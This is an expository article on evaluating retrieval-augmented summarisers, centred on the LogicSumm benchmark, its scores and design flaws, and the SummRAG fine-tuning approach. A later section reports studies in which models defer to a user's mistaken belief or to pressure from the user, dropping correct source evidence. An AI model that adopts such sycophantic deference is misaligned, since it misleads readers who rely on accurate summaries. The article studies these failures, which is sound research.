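# Testing whether language models detect irrelevant or conflicting retrieved documents when asked to summarise

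## How a language model summarises retrieved documents, and what can go wrong

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and its training stops at some date. To have a model write about later events, or about files outside its training data, developers pair it with a search system that finds documents for the model to write from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A retrieval-augmented summariser uses the same method to write summaries.

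The search can return documents on another subject, or documents that contradict each other or a text the user supplied. Whether the summary misleads its reader depends on how the model handles these documents.

### From request to summary

Take an invented case. A user has written a short note: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019. It carries two lanes of traffic over the river Wend." The user asks for a summary of the note, together with anything useful that a search can add. Among the documents in the collection are these:

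- Document A: "Cars first crossed the Harrow Bridge in 2019, after three years of building work."
- Document B: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 2021. It carries two lanes of traffic over the river Wend."
- Document C: "The river Wend holds trout and grayling. The fishing season opens in March."

Before any request arrives, software cuts the collection into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a request comes in, the system turns it into an embedding too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The system then ranks the passages by similarity and keeps the k highest, the "top-k". Lewis and colleagues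 trained their system with k set to 5 or 10. An older kind of search counts the words a passage shares with the request, giving different words different weights. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) tested both kinds of search and calls the whole procedure "retrieve-then-summarize".

The last step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Robust Retrieval-Based Summarization System*, write it as a formula:

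Summary = G(q ⊕ R(q))

Here q is the user's text, R(q) is the top-ranked document, G is the language model and ⊕ means joining two strings end to end. If the user supplies only a topic, the formula becomes G(R(q)), where R(q) may be one or more documents. Either way, the model receives one long string. A developer can add labels such as "retrieved text", but nothing in the string marks which parts are true or relevant.

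The 2020 system processed each passage separately alongside the request and combined the resulting predictions, so it never processed two passages together. Putting all the passages in one prompt at least makes it possible for a model to compare them.

### Why the search returns the wrong documents

A top-k search returns k documents regardless of how many are relevant. If only documents A and B concern the bridge and k is 5, the search returns three irrelevant documents along with them. Raising k retrieves more of the relevant documents, but also more irrelevant ones.

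The irrelevant documents that a search returns tend to resemble the request. Document C mentions the river Wend and something that "opens", so it is closer to the request than a document on tax law is. It is a near-topic document, meaning one that is off topic but easily mistaken for a relevant one. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how much surface resemblance to a query can raise a document's ranking. For each test, they built pairs of documents for 250 queries, changing one feature within each pair. Embedding searches ranked documents higher when they were short, mentioned the subject early or repeatedly, or spelled its name exactly as the query did. In the hardest pairing, one document repeated the name of a video game and never named its publisher, while the other named the publisher in the middle of unrelated sentences. In less than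 10% of cases, the searches ranked the document with the answer higher. The embedding models in that test were a few years old, and newer ones may do better.

Better search can make the irrelevant passages it returns more distracting. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question and one irrelevant passage, and told them to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. They measured distraction as 1 minus the probability of that output. In one of their examples, the question asks for Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and the passage gives his son's. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distracted models more than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, raised the average distraction in the top five places. This is probably because an irrelevant passage must look very relevant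 to be ranked highly by both the search and the reranker, so it also looks relevant to the language model. These were question-answering tests on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but a summariser receives its documents from the same kind of search.

Conflicting documents are even harder to screen out, because two documents can contradict each other by a single word. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took 8,327 short texts and made two versions of each: a faithful rewrite in other words, and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as a magnesium surface changed to a beryllium one. An embedding model rated the altered copy as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases, with average similarities of 0.99 and 0.83. The test used only one small model, and the rewrites were on average five times as long as the originals,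 which explains part of the gap. But in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least, the altered copy still scored 0.12 higher.

Other papers also report that retrieval has trouble telling similar texts apart. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a sentence about funding left its similarity to the original at 0.98, while adding "very well" lowered it to 0.96. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes groups of four near-identical documents that gave different values. For example, three reports of trials of one drug differed in the year, the trial phase and the drug's measured potency. Embedding search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, compared with 25% expected from a random pick. Across the legal, financial and patent collections in *RARE* (2026), retrieval got steadily worse as the documents became more alike.

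Document B is a copy of the user's note with the year changed, so a similarity search will probably rank it above Document A, which agrees with the note in different words. Training can change this somewhat. Adeola's retrained model ranked the faithful rewrite higher in 29% of cases, up from 0.42%. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the length of the embedding limits how many different top-k sets a search can return, whatever the query. Sorting out the search results therefore falls largely to the language model.

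### Three kinds of conflict

Document B contradicts the user's note. It also contradicts Document A, with or without the note. Alternatively, every text in the prompt might give 2019, but the model might have learned a different year in training.

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls that last case a context-memory conflict, where "context" is everything in the prompt and "memory" is what the model learned in training. It groups the other two as inter-context conflicts, since a user's text and a retrieved document are both context. (It also names an intra-memory conflict, where a model gives different answers to the same question worded differently.) The tests that follow concern the two inter-context kinds, which are easier to test cleanly because the tester writes or chooses both texts. A context-memory test first has to establish what is in the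 particular model's memory, and the survey points out that this differs from model to model.

Two documents can differ without contradicting each other. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) sorts the clauses of two texts into three groups. Clauses overlap if they concern the same fact and are compatible, even when one is more detailed. They conflict if they concern the same fact and are incompatible. A clause is unique if nothing in the other text corresponds to it. By these definitions, "opened in 2019" and "opened in May 2019" overlap, and the mention of three years of building work in Document A is unique.

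It is not always clear whether two documents conflict. One of Hossain and Karmaker's examples of a conflict pairs a claim that a policy would reduce household costs with an admission that it could raise costs for some households, and both could well be true. Human annotators who checked the labels in this collection agreed with 83% of the conflict labels, a lower rate than for any other label. The two Harrow Bridge dates might also both be correct, if the bridge closed for repairs and reopened in 2021, or if there are two bridges with that name. The CONFLICTS benchmark sets a different correct response for each kind of disagreement.

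### Detection, disclosure and abstention

A good summariser uses Document A, so its summary gives 2019 and can add the three years of building work. It leaves out Document C, preferably telling the user that the search found nothing relevant there, and continues with the note.

With Document B, the summary should give both years and attribute each to its source. The note should not take precedence just because it is the user's own, since the user asked for a search, and a date that disagrees with the note may be the most useful thing the search found. If Document B is an old planning forecast, the model could reasonably prefer 2019, as long as it tells the reader that it chose between the two years.

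Three terms distinguish the ways a model can succeed or fail. Detection means correctly answering a direct question about whether two texts conflict or whether a document is off topic. Disclosure means telling the reader about the conflict in the summary, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A model can answer "yes, the dates differ" when asked and still write a summary that gives only 2021. Abstention means declining to summarise because the documents contain nothing on the topic. Abstention would be the right response if the user had supplied only the topic "the opening of the Harrow Bridge", with no note, and the search had returned only Document C. It would be a mistake with the note in the prompt, because there would still be something to summarise.

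When a model neither mentions a conflict between sources nor declines to answer, the order of the sources can affect which version the reader gets. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each source contributed to a summary by checking how much more probable the summary became when that source was in the prompt. When several sources described different things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, even though there were about three sources on average. Larger models also drew on their sources unevenly. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, scored between 20 and 34 on a scale from 0 (all sources contribute equally) to 100 (one source supplies everything).

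### How the tests score a summary

Precision and recall come from the study of search. Suppose the collection holds three documents about the bridge, and a search with k set to 5 returns two of them plus three others. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned, 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower one:

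F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 ÷ 1.07 = 0.50

A search that returned the entire collection would have perfect recall and an F1 near zero.

Hossain and Karmaker asked 14 open models to copy out every conflicting pair of clauses from two texts. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached an F1 of 49%, compared with more than 75% for clauses found in only one text. Much of the difficulty was in locating the pairs. Even small models did far better when they were given two sentences and asked how they relate, so a detection score depends heavily on how much of the searching the tester has already done.

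ROUGE (Lin, 2004) measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, which is treated as correct. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, even if other words come between them. Each can be reported as precision, recall or F1.

Let the reference summary be "The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 and carries two lanes of traffic", which has 12 words. A summary that is identical except for the year 2021 shares 11 of them. Its precision and recall are both 11 ÷ 12, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.92. The F1 scores of two accurate summaries are lower:

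| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 2021 and carries two lanes of traffic. | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 2019 (one source gives 2021) and carries two lanes of traffic. | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Since 2019 the Harrow Bridge has taken cars across in two lanes. | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The wrong summary scores highest. The summary that discloses the conflict scores lower because of its four extra words, and the correct paraphrase scores lowest. Adding the disclosure to the reference helps only partly. The summary that discloses the conflict then scores 1.00, but the wrong one still scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1. This weakness also matters when ROUGE is used as a matching rule. Hossain and Karmaker accept an extracted clause as correct if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.6, and a clause with the wrong year easily exceeds that threshold.

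*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses the paraphrase problem. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and some word-matching measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on its sentence, then pairs it with the most similar word in the other text. Averaging these similarities over the summary's words gives precision, averaging over the reference's words gives recall, and F1 combines the two as before. The wrong year still barely lowers the score. If eleven words match at about 1 and "2021" matches "2019" at, say, 0.9, the score is (11 + 0.9) ÷ 12 = 0.99.

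Raw BERTScores also cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which subtracts the typical score b of two unrelated sentences and divides by 1 − b. If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50, so readers cannot compare a raw score from one paper with a rescaled score from another.

Neither measure shows whether the summary disclosed a problem with the documents, but an LLM judge can. This is a second language model that reads the documents and the summary and answers a set question, such as "Does the summary say that the sources give different opening years?" If the answer is yes for 30 summaries out of 50, the score is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60. For LogicSumm, a test built from seven summarising scenarios, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each response handled its scenario correctly, and ROUGE and BERTScore to score the quality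 of the writing.

Language models that judge summaries can favour one because of its position in the prompt or because they wrote it. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge one another's summaries and human ones, and excluded each model's judgements of its own work. The model judges ranked the human summary higher in 70 to 95% of comparisons, close to the 66 to 90% among human raters. Both groups favoured the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, the human advantage shrank or disappeared, and human raters put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ahead. A judge asked only which summary reads better could easily choose a fluent one that contains a factual error, such as a wrong year.

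## LogicSumm: seven scenarios for a user's text and a retrieved document

LogicSumm tests whether language models handle off-topic and conflicting documents correctly when they summarise. Liu and colleagues built it in 2024 and describe it as the first evaluation pipeline for retrieval-augmented summarisation. It resembles the Harrow Bridge case because three of its seven scenarios include a user's text and a retrieved document in the same prompt.

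Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests. They asked FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, for a summary about Peking duck but supplied a passage about ChatGPT, which the model copied. They then asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, about uses of ChatGPT in finance but supplied a passage about teachers who felt threatened by ChatGPT. Llama 2 replied "Certainly!" and offered a summary of ChatGPT's uses in finance. Neither request included an instruction to check whether the passage fitted the topic. LogicSumm's prompts do include one, and with them the same Llama 2 model chose the correct action in most off-topic cases.

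### Four aspects and seven scenarios

LogicSumm divides summarising requests into four types, which Liu and colleagues call aspects. As before, q is what the user supplies, R is the search, G is the language model and ⊕ joins two strings:

- Aspect 1: Summary = G(R_top1(q))
- Aspect 2: Summary = G(q)
- Aspect 3: Summary = G(q ⊕ R_top1(q))
- Aspect 4: Summary = G(R_topk(q))

In Aspects 1 and 4, q is only a topic, such as "the opening of the Harrow Bridge", while in Aspects 2 and 3 it is a whole text. Although the first formula gives the model only a document, the actual prompt also includes the topic, which the model needs to judge relevance.

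The four aspects contain seven scenarios:

| Scenario | What the model receives | Correct response | Where the texts come from | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A topic and one document | Summarise the document if it is on topic; otherwise reply that it is not | A news article with its own topic, or with an unrelated one | 57 and 48 |
| 3 | A user's text alone | Summarise it | A news article | 50 |
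| 4 | A user's text and an off-topic document | Point out that the document is off topic and summarise only the user's text | Two random news articles | 36 |
| 5 | A user's text and a document that agrees with it | Summarise both | Two texts by GPT-4 Turbo on the same subtopic | 50 |
| 6 | A user's text and a document that contradicts it | Report a conflict | A news article and a copy that GPT-4 Turbo altered | 43 |
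| 7 | A topic and several documents | Summarise only the relevant ones | Five relevant documents, plus none, three or five irrelevant ones | 98 |

The news articles come from the public collections CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted a topic from an article to make an on-topic pair. For the agreeing pairs, GPT-4 Turbo proposed topics on which it could write factual stories, then wrote two documents on the same subtopic. For the conflicting pairs, it changed numbers or dates in an article, or reversed a fact. The original article served as the user's text and the altered copy as the retrieved document.

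In the first six scenarios, Liu and colleagues paired the texts themselves instead of using a search, so the R in the formulas only stands in for one. This gives them control over the correct answer, but it also means that the off-topic documents are not the kind a search tends to return.

### A prompt with three branches

The three scenarios that combine a user's text with a retrieved document share one prompt, so its wording does not give away which kind of case the model has received. The prompt labels one text as the user's and the other as the retrieved one. It tells the model to check whether the two are relevant to each other and, if they are, whether they conflict. The model must then follow one of three branches:

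- If the texts are unrelated, state this and summarise only the user's text.
- If they are related but conflict, return one set sentence reporting an information conflict.
- If they are related and agree, state this and summarise both.

Given the note about the Harrow Bridge, a model should take the first branch for Document C, which is about trout and grayling, and the third for Document A, which mentions the three years of building work. It should take the second for Document B, which gives the year 2021. The correct reply in that case is only a sentence saying that the user's text and the retrieved text conflict, so the user gets no summary and does not learn that the conflict is about the year.

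The prompt for a topic and a single document is simpler. If the document is relevant to the topic, the model should say so and summarise it. Otherwise, it should reply only that the document is not relevant.

Liu and colleagues also tried two variants of these prompts on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first uses "chain of thought" wording, which tells the model to work through the task step by step. This technique is usually meant to make a model write out its reasoning before it answers, but the prompt still tells the model to open its reply with the verdict, which leaves little room for that. The second variant adds a worked example to the step-by-step wording.

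### The scores

Logical accuracy is the share of cases in which the model takes the right branch, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The models below all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a historical baseline and a poor guide to current models.

| Model and prompt | Topic (1) | Topic (2) | Off topic (4) | Agreeing (5) | Conflicting (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
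| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Jurassic | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B, plain instructions | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | – |
| Mistral-7B, step by step with an example | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.88 | – |

Scenario 3 has no logical accuracy score because it requires no decision. For Scenario 7, Liu and colleagues report that score only for SummRAG, a version of Mistral-7B that they trained on these scenarios. SummRAG also raised the conflict score to 0.79.

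The first four models handled relevance well, except for AI21 Labs' Jurassic, which scored 0.58. All four did much worse on conflicts. Picking one of the three branches at random would score about 0.33, so Jurassic did no better than guessing.

The ranking of the other three means little. Claude 2 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by three or four cases out of 43, and the 95% confidence interval around Claude 2's score, about 0.46 to 0.74, includes all three scores. Jurassic's score is clearly below theirs.

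A conflict score also needs to be read alongside the score for agreeing texts, since a model that always reported a conflict would score 1.00 on conflicting texts and 0 on agreeing ones. Averaging the two scores gives 0.80 for Claude 2, 0.76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.71 for Llama 2 and 0.63 for Jurassic. With the plain instructions, Mistral-7B averages only 0.36. Its conflict score of 0.58 looks as good as the other models', but it mishandled 43 of the 50 agreeing pairs. Liu and colleagues do not report how many it treated as conflicts and how many as off topic. If at least 30 of the 43 were false reports of conflict, Mistral-7B reported conflicts more often when the texts agreed than when they disagreed.

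Small changes to the prompt greatly changed Mistral-7B's scores. The step-by-step wording raised its score on the agreeing pairs from 0.14 to 0.80 and its Scenario 1 score from 0.29 to 0.88. Adding an example then lowered its Scenario 2 score from 1.00 to 0.19. These changes are larger than most of the differences between models. Each of the other models was tested with one prompt, so some of their errors may also come from the prompt's wording.

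Liu and colleagues give no conflict scores for the step-by-step prompts, saying only that this approach had trouble with conflicts. The prompts' wording may explain why. The plain prompt explicitly instructs the model to check for a conflict, whereas the step-by-step versions list only the relevance check as a step and mention conflict just as the condition for one branch. Their worked example also stops at relevance. Because the prompts differ in these instructions too, the comparison cannot show that step-by-step reasoning itself makes conflicts harder to detect.

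A question-answering test from the same year also found low detection rates. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) gave models a question and five Wikipedia passages, then added another passage that supported a wrong answer. The prompt told the models to look for contradictions. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, detected the conflict in 8 to 21% of cases across four sets of questions. Mistral-7B detected it in 30 to 52%, and Orca 2, another small open model, in less than 1% on all four sets. Comparing six passages was probably harder than comparing LogicSumm's two texts, although the models and the kinds of text also differed.

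### Which scenario has the relevant document?

Scenarios 1 and 2 each give the model a topic and one document. The document is relevant in one scenario and off topic in the other, but Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about which scenario is which.

In the paper's description of how the data was built, Scenario 1 pairs an article with its own topic and Scenario 2 pairs it with an unrelated one. The appendix reverses this numbering. In the sample dialogue included in GPT-4 Turbo's instructions for writing Scenario 1 dialogues, a user asks about an incident involving Chen Xing, the search returns a passage about ChatGPT, and the assistant replies that the passage does not concern the request.

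The summary-quality results support the appendix. Liu and colleagues report ROUGE and BERTScore for Scenario 2 but not Scenario 1, and only a relevant document should lead to a summary they could score. They say they left out the other scenarios because the retrieved text in those was irrelevant.

Mistral-7B's scores with the topic prompt also suggest that Scenario 1 is the off-topic one. The prompt's worked example asks about ChatGPT in finance, supplies a general description of ChatGPT, and gives "not relevant" as the answer. After this example, the model scored 1.00 on Scenario 1 and 0.19 on Scenario 2. If Scenario 1 is off-topic, the model probably copied the example's verdict. Otherwise, an example of rejecting a document would have made the model accept nearly everything, which would be strange.

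The plain-instruction scores are less helpful. When the prompt included a user's text, Mistral-7B rejected too many documents, scoring 1.00 on off-topic pairs and 0.14 on agreeing ones. The same tendency would explain its 0.29 on Scenario 1 only if the document in that scenario were relevant. But the two prompts differ, so the model may not err in the same direction on both.

The scores also suggest that the list of sample sizes may use one numbering and the table of scores the other. Scenario 1 is listed with 57 cases, but its score of 0.29 is impossible with that number, because 16 correct answers would give 0.28 and 17 would give 0.30. With 48 cases, 14 correct answers give 0.29. All the other Scenario 1 scores also fit 48 cases, and all the Scenario 2 scores fit 57. This is weak evidence, though, because other scores don't fit their listed sample sizes either. No whole number of correct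 answers gives 0.84 out of 36 or 0.52 out of 43. All the off-topic scores would fit 32 cases, so some cases may have been dropped before scoring.

Scenario 1 in the table of scores is probably the off-topic case. If so, Mistral-7B with plain instructions summarised an off-topic document about seven times in ten, and Jurassic rejected 42% of relevant ones. If the numbering is the other way round, Mistral-7B rejected most of the relevant documents and Jurassic summarised many off-topic ones. The difference matters when choosing a model, since a summary on the wrong subject can mislead a reader, while a needless refusal is mostly a nuisance. Anyone reusing these two columns should first check the numbering in the released dataset.

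### Weaknesses in the design

LogicSumm prompts the model to look for a conflict, which ordinary summary requests rarely do. Its scores therefore measure detection. A later section covers whether models disclose conflicts without being asked.

A more serious problem is that the correct response to a conflict contains no summary. A model that summarised the Harrow Bridge note and gave both years with their sources would serve the user better than one that returned the set sentence, but it would break the instruction to return only that sentence. Liu and colleagues do not explain how GPT-4 Turbo judged such answers. A model can also earn full credit by reporting a conflict without identifying it. It could misread the sentence about traffic lanes, overlook the two dates, and still be marked correct.

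*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses finer labels for a related task, in which a model summarises a document containing a false claim, such as 2+2=5. An LLM judge assigns the labels. One is for summaries that report the claim faithfully and add a separate note that it may be wrong. Others are for refusals to summarise, summaries that treat the document as fiction or a thought experiment, and summaries that silently replace the claim with its opposite. The document conflicts with general knowledge rather than a user's text, but the labels would easily carry over to LogicSumm. LogicSumm's correct response to a conflict would be closest to a refusal. A summary that reported 2021 from the retrieved document and noted that the user's text gives 2019 would get the first label. A summary that attributed 2019 to the retrieved document would get the last.

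The off-topic documents are too easy to spot. Two random news articles usually have nothing in common, whereas a real search tends to return more distracting documents that are close to the topic, like the passage about the river Wend. The models scored 0.84 to 1.00 when given a user's text and an off-topic document, but they would probably score lower with real search results.

The worked example in the prompt is much harder than the cases in the test. Its user's text describes the Ragdoll, a cat breed with blue eyes and a silky coat, and its retrieved text describes domestic short-haired cats, which belong to no particular breed. The example labels the two texts irrelevant to each other and summarises only the Ragdoll text. This is defensible if the user wants a summary about Ragdolls, since the second text adds nothing about them. But both texts describe kinds of cat, and someone writing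 about cats in general might well want both. The prompt never defines relevance, so models have to infer its meaning from the example, which sets a stricter standard than the word usually suggests. This part of the test includes no near-topic documents, so its scores don't measure whether a model learned that standard.

The wording of Liu and colleagues' texts may also reveal which scenario a pair belongs to. The off-topic pairs are unrelated articles, the agreeing pairs are separately written texts on one subtopic, and the conflicting pairs are near-copies. A program could therefore sort many of the cases by measuring how much wording the texts share, without checking whether their facts agree. The low conflict scores suggest that the 2023 models did not use this pattern, but it could partly explain a newer model's high score, especially if the model had trained on similar data. A better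 test would include near-copies that agree and conflicting texts in quite different words.

Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, make a related criticism of conflict tests that rely heavily on swapping one name for another. They generate conflicts from a knowledge graph, a network whose links each record a fact, such as the year a bridge opened. Some of their conflicts appear only when a reader combines several facts. For example, suppose that a document says the Harrow Bridge opened one year before the town library, and that the library opened in 2018. The bridge must then have opened in 2017, which contradicts the user's note even though the document never gives a date for the bridge. Lee and colleagues found that both open and proprietary models had trouble detecting conflicts, particularly those requiring several steps, and often could not locate the contradiction. LogicSumm would miss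 that last failure because it does not require the model to locate the conflict.

In LogicSumm, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the agreeing documents, introduced the conflicts, produced the reference summaries and judged the answers. Liu and colleagues describe no human check that the supposedly agreeing texts agree, or that each alteration creates a contradiction. If two supposedly agreeing texts gave different figures, a model that flagged the difference would lose a point. The judging is probably the least worrying part, since the models are prompted to use set phrases that an LLM judge should recognise easily. GPT-4 Turbo was also not among the models tested, so it did not mark its own answers. The reference summaries are a bigger concern, because ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries whose wording resembles GPT-4 Turbo's.

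The models' quality scores differ only slightly. On Scenario 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B all have a BERTScore F1 of 0.89 or 0.90, and their ROUGE-1 scores range from 0.42 to 0.48. These scores are close to the ones they get when summarising a user's text on its own.

Liu and colleagues scored quality only in Scenarios 2 and 3, on the grounds that the other scenarios involve irrelevant text. But in the agreeing pairs both texts are relevant, and the model has to combine them. Irrelevance is not a good reason to leave out the off-topic pairs either, because the model should still summarise the user's text without adding anything from the other document. A model could correctly say that a document about trout is irrelevant and still include trout in the summary. Logical accuracy would reflect this error only if the judge read the summary as well as the statement about relevance.

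Finally, a third of the cases with a user's text and a retrieved document contain a conflict, which is probably more than most users would meet. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The share of summarising requests that involve a conflict could be higher or lower than this, depending on the collection and on how many facts each text contains.

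False alarms become a larger problem when conflicts are rare. Suppose that 33 requests in 1,000 involve a conflict and a model detects 60% of them, as Claude 2 did in LogicSumm, giving about 20 correct warnings. If the model also reports a conflict in 5% of the other 967 requests, it gives about 48 false warnings, and most of its warnings are wrong. In LogicSumm's format, a user who receives a false warning would also get no summary. The 50 agreeing pairs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate this low, because even the three models with perfect scores on them could have a true error rate of several per cent.

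### Later tests of a user's text against a source

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat LogicSumm's conflict scenario with newer models and a summary as the output. The closest ones have models answer questions or check claims. Unlike LogicSumm, they examine whether a model follows the user or the source when the two disagree.

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models using retrieval-augmented generation tend to favour the user's prompt when it contradicts information from the database. They call this authority bias. A model with this bias would summarise the Harrow Bridge note by keeping 2019 and dropping the 2021 in Document B. LogicSumm would count that as a failure because the model did not report the conflict. But in most of LogicSumm's conflicting pairs, favouring the user would still give the correct fact, since the user's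 text is the original article and the retrieved document is the altered copy. In practice the retrieved document will sometimes be the correct one, so a fair test would need to alter each side equally often.

Two papers from autumn 2026 report that models can favour a source over the user if the prompt presents the source as trustworthy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user believes. In one experiment, the user endorsed one wrong answer and a separate source endorsed another. A second run swapped the two answers so that neither side would win merely because its answer was more plausible. When models changed their original answer, they usually switched to the one endorsed by the source presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

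Another experiment in the same paper compared prompts that told the model the user would see its answer with prompts that had no user to please. The models followed a user's false belief no more often when they expected the user to see the answer. This suggests that they treat the user's statement partly as evidence, rather than simply trying to please the reader. If so, a wrong date in the user's note could affect the summary even if the summary was for somebody else.

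*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses "authority bias" to mean deference to a source, which is nearly the opposite of how Li and colleagues use it. The paper compares two sentences that endorse the same wrong answer, one beginning "According to the verified source" and the other presenting the user as a self-described domain expert. In the models for which it shows results, the sentence citing a verified source led to more wrong answers. The paper also argues that deference to a source and deference to a user work differently inside a model, so that training a model to resist a mistaken user may not help it resist a mistaken source.

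These results do not necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, because a passage from a database and a sentence that calls its source "verified" are different kinds of evidence, and labels appear to matter a great deal. LogicSumm labels its texts only as the user's and the retrieved one. Adding a label such as "verified" to either text in its 43 conflicting pairs would be an easy way to test whether labels affect summaries as well as short answers.

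In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) used longer source texts. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, an official review in which experts rate their confidence in each claim as low, medium, high or very high. They asked 19 models of up to 32 billion parameters to choose the correct rating. Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added the assessment's description of the evidence, then its account of the gaps in research, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. In most conditions, the user also disputed the correct rating by stating a different belief, expressing doubt or citing experts who disagreed.

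With only the claim and no pressure from the user, Mistral-7B chose correctly 52.9% of the time. When the user cited dissenting climate scientists, this fell to 4.3%. Adding the description of the evidence raised it to 38.1%. Adding the research gaps lowered it slightly, to 35.8%, and adding the experts' explanation raised it to 58.6%. That explanation uses the assessment's standard terms for confidence, so the prompt largely revealed the answer, but the model still chose wrongly about four times in ten.

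Other models reacted to different kinds of pressure. The accuracy of Llama 3 models fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% when the user cited experts, but to 14.7% when the user asked whether they were sure. Larger models were not always more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were also more susceptible to pressure when the research gaps were added. If summarisers behave the same way, they could favour a confident user's text over a retrieved document that openly discusses its uncertainties.

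A good summary would report that the user and the assessment disagreed, but the models in this test could answer only with one of four letters. The results therefore show which side a model takes when it has to choose, but give little evidence of how often it would disclose the disagreement if it could.

Two other papers from 2026 deal with deep research agents, systems that run many searches and write a report from the results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model check a supplied document against the web. The model identifies the document's main numerical claims, searches for evidence for or against them, and checks whether the institution cited in the document publishes such work. It then returns a verdict of "real" or "mis", with a confidence level and its reasoning. This goes further than LogicSumm because the model has to find the opposing evidence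 itself. But "mis" also covers claims for which the search finds no support. If no website mentioned the Harrow Bridge, the user's accurate note could receive that verdict even though nothing contradicted it.

*MiroEval* (2026) evaluates reports that may draw on both the web and files supplied with the task. An evaluating agent breaks each report into statements, looks for evidence about each one in both places, and labels it by how well it fits that evidence. For the Harrow Bridge, the agent would check the sentence "The bridge opened in 2021" against both the user's note and Document B, so it would see the conflicting dates even if the report gave only one.

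## SummRAG: training a model on the scenarios, and summarising sets with off-topic documents

Rewording LogicSumm's prompts raised Mistral-7B's score on some scenarios but lowered it on others, so Liu and colleagues tried changing the model instead. Their system, SummRAG, generates dialogues that show the right response in each scenario and fine-tunes Mistral-7B on them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of texts. SummRAG also has the model read retrieved documents one at a time instead of all in one prompt.

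### Training on dialogues

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the dialogues. For each one, they gave it the texts for a scenario, an example dialogue and a list of markers to insert wherever the assistant makes a decision. One pair of markers records whether the request needs a search, and another records whether the retrieved text is relevant. Three more markers match the branches of LogicSumm's prompt for a user's text and a retrieved document.

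If the user's text were the note about the Harrow Bridge and the search returned Document C, about trout, the assistant's turn would contain Document C, the marker for irrelevant text, the marker for continuing with the user's text, and a summary of the note. If the search returned Document B instead, which gives 2021, the turn would contain the conflict marker.

In the sample dialogue for off-topic pairs, the user asks the assistant to check for conflicts. If the conflict dialogues begin with the same request, a model trained on SummRAG learns to detect conflicts when asked, but may not detect them when the user only asks for a summary.

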